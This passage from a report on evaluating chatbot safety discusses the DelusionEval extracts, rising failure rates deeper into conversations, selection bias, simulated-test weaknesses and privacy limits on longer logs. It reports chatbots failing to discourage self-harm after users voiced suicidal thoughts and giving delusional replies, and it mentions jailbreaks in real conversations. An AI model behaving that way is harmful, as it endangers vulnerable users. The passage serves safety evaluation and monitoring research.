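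*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a related data set drawn from the same kind of logs, tests how chatbots behave at different depths of a conversation. It has 589 extracts of up to 20 messages from 18 people. A chatbot receives the real conversation up to a user's message and writes the next reply, which a judge model scores. When the researchers added the 350 messages before the extract, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for similar replies earlier in the conversation.

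This is evidence from real conversations that chatbots fail more often later on. A test that uses only the last 20 messages would therefore make both the chatbot and the safety system look better than they are. When Akpinar and colleagues ran their classifiers on these extracts, risky replies clustered in neighbouring turns far more often than expected by chance. This supports using windows and accumulated scores, but the extracts were chosen because they contained harm, so the clustering may be weaker in ordinary chats.

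Moore and colleagues picked conversations in which the chatbot's replies had gone badly, which also makes new chatbots look improved. Of all the original replies, 86.2% were delusional in the relevant categories, and GPT-4o had written about 64% of them. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same extracts, the rate was only 50.3%. Much of the drop probably reflects chance, because most of the original replies came from the same model and a model's replies vary. Any new model or safeguard should therefore be compared with a fresh run of the old one, not with the original transcript.

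Tests with simulated conversations have different weaknesses. The detector of Sheta and colleagues looked almost perfect when tested with harmless chats that a model had written about subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. It did much worse on conversations with real users, who also discuss sensitive subjects for good reasons. Some of that drop may not reflect real errors, because the real conversations include genuine jailbreaks, which the test counted as harmless. The grooming chats used volunteers rather than real victims, and Vogt and colleagues note that these chats lack the threats and extortion found in real cases.

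Privacy limits what outsiders can do about this gap. Moore and colleagues released the 20-message extracts but not the longer histories, because they could not reliably remove identifying details from so much text. A 20-message extract contains ten of the student's turns, too few to test whether a system catches harm that begins at turn 181. Operators have the full conversations, so they could run such tests themselves or let outside researchers run them under supervision.

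An operator can replay a real log through a classifier to find exactly when it would have raised an alarm, but not what would have happened next. If the system had changed its reply at turn 184, the student might have written something different at turn 185, and the rest of the transcript would no longer apply. To measure whether alarms improve outcomes, the operator needs a live trial or simulated users, who may not behave like real ones.
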